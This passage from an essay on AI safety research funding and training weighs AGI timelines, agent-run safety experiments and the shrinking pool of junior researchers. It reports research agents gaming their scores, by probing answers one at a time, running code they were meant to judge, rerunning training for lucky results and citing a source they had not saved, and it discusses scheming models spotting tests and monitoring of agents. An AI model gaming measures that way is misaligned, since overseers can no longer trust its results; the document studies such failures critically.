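METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and by the same calculation AI's part would be between 1.2 and 2.4. These ranges are wide and describe only one company. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have also moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

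Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

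Other forecasts fall in between. In an interview that Robert Wilbin summarises, Ajeya Cotra says she expects AI to surpass the best people at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this could take only three or four years, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese account of Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

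The table shows how long people who start training in 2027 could work before each of three possible dates for automation. It assumes that an established researcher needs six months to change fields and that a doctorate takes four to six years.

| Training begun in 2027 | Ready | Working years before the end of 2027 | Before the end of 2032 | Before the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12-week fellowship, from January** | Spring 2027 | ¾ | 5¾ | 13¾ |
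| **Established researcher changing fields, from January** | Summer 2027 | ½ | 5½ | 13½ |
| **Doctorate, from autumn** | 2031–2033 | None | 0–1 | 7–9 |
| **First degree and then a doctorate, from autumn** | 2035–2037 | None | None | 3–5 |

If the earliest date is right, training helps only people who can be ready within a few months, such as experienced engineers, security specialists and officials who already know how government works. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, fellowships have time to produce results, but doctoral students contribute mainly through the research they do as students, so their supervisors could schedule the most urgent part of a thesis first. If it arrives around 2040, doctorates and professorships become much more useful, because someone who graduates in 2031 could supervise students who also finish in time.

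A doctoral scholarship is therefore useful mainly if progress is slow. Funding one is still reasonable even for a funder who thinks Lifland and colleagues are probably right. If AI replaces researchers in 2027, the money will have been wasted, but the largest funders are currently shorter of staff than of money. If that takes until 2040 and nobody has paid for doctorates, the shortage of supervisors could last for years.

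The dates also depend on what governments do. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement. A pause would give students time to finish their training, and an agreement would create work for them, since each country would need inspectors and evaluators its own government trusts.

### What AI agents have done in safety research

Forecasts of automation matter less to a safety researcher if AI can build better AI before it can make AI safe. In 2026, Anthropic ran two experiments to test whether AI agents could do safety research themselves.

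In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of a problem people may face with AGI, which is how to supervise a system more capable than oneself. A weak model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is the share of the gap it recovers:

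(student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, or 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They did better when the researchers started each one in a different broad direction, because otherwise most soon settled on similar ideas.

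The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answer was correct. On a programming task, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. Blocking one trick led them to find others.

The results didn't transfer reliably either. One of two successful methods worked on both mathematics and programming problems, but the other failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers had tried only one way of getting the model's judgements, and they suspect they applied the method badly.

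In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. The agents could see their scores on several tests but not the test questions. A separate program checked the trained models on another test that the agents didn't know about.

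The leading method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases, and the gains mostly held on larger models. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

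The contest favored the agents, because the people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help, even when each of five agents had a different one. That result is better evidence that agents can choose their own methods, at least when someone has already chosen the tests.

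Some of the improvement may also have come with a loss of ability. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because the samples were too small to rule out chance, so their check could detect only a large loss. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent repeating the same training to get a lucky score. None of these became a winning method. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the results better.

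### Who designs the tests

The agents at Anthropic worked towards scores that people had designed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on safety research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If agents could also design those measures, people would have much less left to do.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta in which researchers asked an agent to create a test for other research agents and improve it over ten rounds. The test had to be hard but fair, so AI judges rejected impossible or broken tasks. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in creating the tests, then tried the best version.

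Without human help, the agent produced a test that was far too easy to be useful, and Claude scored 98% on it. When a person specified the subject in one sentence, Claude scored 83% on the resulting test, which asked whether replies to reviewers resolved their objections. When a person wrote detailed instructions and chose the sources, the score fell to 66%. On another subject, recognising research ideas that had already failed, the detailed instructions lowered the score only from 91% to 84%.

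These comparisons are small, with ten tasks in each test and only a single run without human help. People also supplied instructions and sources, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Li and colleagues expect the advantage of human help to change as models improve. For now, their result suggests that an experienced researcher's time is better spent deciding what to measure than proposing ways to raise a score.

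### Why mathematics is easier to automate

AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

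People had to make sure that the statement in Lean meant the same as the Riemann hypothesis. The checker then verified the proof, so nobody needed to read all 17.4 million lines. An agent can use the same checker to find out immediately whether a step works, so it can try again thousands of times without misleading anyone.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like this "crisp", because experts agree on what counts as success. Writing code for an experiment is usually crisp too. Deciding what the experiment shows about a future AGI is "fuzzy", because experts may disagree, and even when they agree, they may be wrong. A computer can't check the claim "this system will never act against its makers" in Lean, because nobody knows how to state it precisely for a large model in the real world. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence,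 such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

Researchers in other sciences also face fuzzy questions, but they can usually correct their mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and they gave up the idea after later experiments and theoretical work. An AI developer that wrongly judges an AGI to be safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

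Some parts of safety research are closer to mathematics. For example, a cryptographer could use AI to prove that a method for checking a rival's claims reveals only whether they are true. The proof would not show whether someone had tampered with the chip that runs the method, so people would still have to inspect the hardware.

### How good research can support a wrong conclusion

Safety assessments also combine many results, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research will make this harder. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies find no sign of this, and each result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become

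2¹⁰ : 1 = 1,024 : 1,

and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten studies depend on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they may be worth no more than one study. The odds are then 2 : 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model are likely to share more of them because they have the same training. Models may also make mistakes that people don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test as "scheming_test.py", a name from which the model being tested could work out that it is in a test. Because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

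This is a strong argument against trusting automated research, but it gives less support for trusting people, since Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to make systematic errors too. They suggest looking for better ways to combine people and AI. For instance, researchers could give non-experts a problem whose answer experts know and see which kinds of AI help lead them to the answer. Training programmes could use the same exercises to teach newcomers to judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

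### People or computing power

People who want more automated research can point out that AI labour is cheap and available immediately. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, $10 million would buy about 455,000 agent-hours. The same money could support three research groups for a total of 48 person-years, or about 96,000 hours.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, proposes a way to spend much more on AI safety. A team would first receive perhaps $5 million, including $3 million for computing, to show that more spending improved safety on some agreed measure. If it did, the team would get $14 million and then $108 million, of which $100 million would go on automated work. Funders would continue their ordinary grants for people. The post suggests starting with work such as monitoring AI agents, where one team can invent attacks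 while another tries to detect them.

Agents may learn to raise the score without making anything safer. The post accepts this risk and says that funders should stop a programme if it keeps happening, but funders might not notice it. Wen and colleagues discovered tricks they hadn't anticipated, even in an experiment where they knew the correct answers. Li and colleagues found that research agents are still not good enough at pinpointing cheating in research. An AI judge did catch one of their agents citing a book chapter when it had saved only a university home page, so AI can help with simpler checks.

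Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects that safety research will have to be automated anyway. He thinks better ways of grading AI's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI will find a solution while progress is speeding up. If safety research does come to depend on AI, a country with excellent researchers but no computing power for that research could still be too slow.

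It would also be too slow if there were computers but nobody to direct them. For $10 million, a funder could repeat the April experiment about 550 times, but someone would have to find 550 problems worth solving and measures that agents couldn't easily cheat. Wen and colleagues doubt that this requires much research taste, since trying many ideas may work as well as choosing the right one. That is plausible when a computer can score the ideas, but otherwise a person has to judge each one.

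Schulman thinks the last job left to people will be deciding what they want AI to do. Charlie O'Neill, who took part in the same debate and leads model training at the AI company Baseten, similarly distinguishes improving a known measure from changing the question. OpenAI's early language models came from a researcher's decision to have a model predict the next word of ordinary text, at a time when DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games. O'Neill attributes that decision to human intuition and thinks nobody would have reached it by trying to improve an existing score. Nobody knows whether AI will learn to make decisions like this, so a funder shouldn't rely on people always being better at them.

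Computing power and experienced people are therefore mostly complements. A grant for automated research should pay for someone to design the measures and for a separate team to look for ways the agents cheated. Such research has less need for junior researchers to run experiments.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

The employers whom MATS Research interviewed found AI tools much more useful to senior engineers than to juniors, and expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Some AI companies were already looking for people who could both choose experiments and run them quickly.

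Ordinary software companies show signs of the same change. The Engineering Manager's *Who will be the senior engineers of 2035?* cites a Harvard study in which junior employment at companies adopting AI fell 7.7% relative to other companies within six quarters. It also cites a survey in which 54% of engineering leaders planned to hire fewer juniors. Safety organisations are too small and unusual for these figures to show what they will do, but they face the same temptation to hire fewer juniors.

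In *Junior engineers tragedy of the commons*, a former MongoDB engineer explains that companies used to train people almost by accident. They hired juniors to write code, and the juniors learned by meeting their seniors' standards. Even if a junior left after two years, the code had been worth the salary. Once AI can write that code, a company that hires a junior pays mainly for training, and a competitor may get the benefit. Each company would therefore prefer that others train the experienced engineers it will want in 2035. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* adds that seniors may stop delegating work to juniors.

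In the supervision model, with the other variables at their starting values, the number of senior researchers grows by 20% a year if each trains three juniors, but doesn't grow if each trains only one. The effect of training fewer juniors would be hard to see for about three years, while people already in training finished. Employers who then noticed a shortage would need another three years to correct it.

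Training new researchers now won't matter much if AI replaces senior researchers by 2028. If progress is slower, cutting junior posts too early could leave the field short of supervisors in the 2030s, when it may have many more AI results to check. Philanthropic funders and governments are better placed than companies to prevent this shortage, because they benefit wherever a researcher ends up working.

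But they would have to pay for a different kind of junior post. A newcomer could learn by repeating an agent's experiment, looking for ways the agent might have cheated, and defending a conclusion to a senior researcher. The agents in Anthropic's experiments recorded their failed attempts as well as their successes, which would give students far more examples of bad ideas than published papers do. Supervisors would still need to make students attempt some problems without AI, because people who have never done the work may struggle to tell when an agent has done it badly.
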